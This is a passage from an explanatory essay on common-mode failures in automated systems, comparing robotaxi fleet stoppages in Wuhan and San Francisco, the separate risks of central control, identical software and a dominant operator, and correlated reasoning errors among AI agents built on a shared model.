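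The absence of reported injuries in Wuhan is weaker evidence in their favour. If each of 100 stopped cars had a 3 per cent chance of being involved in an injury, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no injuries. At that rate, about 90 cars in a stoppage of 3,000 would be involved in an injury. The true risk may be far lower, but the rear-end collisions in Wuhan suggest it is not zero.

### Storms, power cuts and human drivers

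Human drivers also fail at the same time. Waymo attributed the gridlock in the San Francisco blackout mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, which forced police to direct traffic. The company has an interest in this explanation, but its cars were only a small part of the city's traffic. Barmann reported that firefighters rescued two people from their cars in deep water during the November flood.

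Fortune (2025) described an online debate after the blackout about whether it was wrong to expect robotaxis to drive cautiously, given how chaotically people drive in an emergency. Waiting may well be the better choice for a single car at a dangerous junction, but traffic as a whole benefits when drivers behave differently from one another. At a dark signal, some drivers wait too long and others push ahead, which causes crashes but keeps some vehicles moving. Cars running the same program are more likely to hesitate at every junction for the same reason.

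Human drivers and robotaxis both need passable roads and can lose time when signals fail, but robotaxis also need a working backend. They can stop on an evening when other traffic is running normally, as they did in Wuhan. A city might still be better off with them if they handled floods and power cuts much better than people do, but San Francisco's experience in 2025 and 2026 does not yet show that.

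### Identical software and a dominant operator

Central control is different from identical software and dominance by a single company, two features of robotaxi fleets that are easily confused with it. Three hypothetical cities, each with 1,000 self-driving cars and only one of these features, show the difference. In the first, 1,000 households own identical cars that never contact a backend. In the second, ten taxi companies use different driving software but share one backend run by an outside firm. In the third, one company owns every car, but the cars have ten different driving programs and no backend, so passengers hail them in the street.

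| Feature | Cars affected if a backend fails | Cars affected by a defect in one driving program | Cars affected if regulators suspend one taxi company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical software | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Central control | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Dominant operator | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

Household cars running the same software without central control could still all stop on the same morning if that software mishandled a date. Nobody could repair them remotely, so each owner would need a technician. Abolishing central control would therefore leave a city exposed to common-mode failure and remove one of the best ways to recover from it.

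If the shared backend failed, all ten taxi companies would lose contact with their cars, but the cars might not behave alike. Some could drive to an exit while others stopped in their lanes. The failures would have a common cause but not necessarily a common mode, and fewer cars would block the road than if they all stopped.

A dominant company creates a different weakness, since its bankruptcy or a regulator's order could remove every robotaxi in the city without any breakdown. Wuhan seems to have suffered from both central control and reliance on one company. The stoppage on 31 March most probably began in the backend or a link to it, and Apollo Go's service was then suspended for months.

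More competitors would have reduced the effect of the suspension, but they might not have prevented a mass stoppage. Rival companies can rent servers from the same cloud provider or buy the same driving software. Chinese robotaxi companies already supply their technology to local fleet operators overseas, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, so competing taxi brands might run the same software.

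Central control makes a fleet fragile mainly when the cars need it minute to minute, so the conclusion of the fragility argument is too broad. If the cars can park without the backend, an operator can use it to assign rides and send updates, keeping most of the advantages of central control while avoiding much of the danger.

### Agents that share a model

Parts of other automated infrastructure can fail together even when no central system breaks. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) discusses AI agents that help run cloud computing services. These agents are programs that use an AI model to interpret a goal, gather information and act on it.

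Engineers often run several copies of an important computer system and act on the majority result. He and Yu point out that AI agents may not fail independently, because they can share training data, instructions or biases. They call it a "correlated reasoning failure" when several agents make the same false inference. In their example, three monitoring agents from one model family mistake a brief timeout for broken hardware and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment.

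The arithmetic is similar to that for the two pressure sensors. Suppose each agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong about once in 3,400 decisions. If a tenth of each agent's errors are shared by all three, a wrong majority occurs about four times as often, or once in 800 decisions. If they share every error, three agents are no more reliable than one, although their agreement may give staff false confidence.

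This danger comes from identical software, so it would remain even if each agent ran on its own computer. If the agents also sent their requests to the same company's servers, one failure there could stop them all from working.

He and Yu propose sending critical decisions to agents of different kinds and acting only if enough of them reach an equivalent answer. That should help where the agents make different mistakes, but models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and so may share some mistakes. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it is unclear how much protection it would give. Asking several models also takes time, and a moving robotaxi usually cannot wait the few seconds that a cloud service often can before switching to backup equipment.

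The premise about stopping varies most between kinds of infrastructure. In the failover example, the agents did harm by acting, and waiting would have been safer because the timeout was temporary. Agents balancing supply and demand on a power grid could not simply wait, because demand would keep changing. The availability of substitutes also varies. A shop whose warehouse robots stop may lose a day's orders to competitors, but if most banks used the same model to manage their payment systems, a failure might leave customers with no other bank to turn to.
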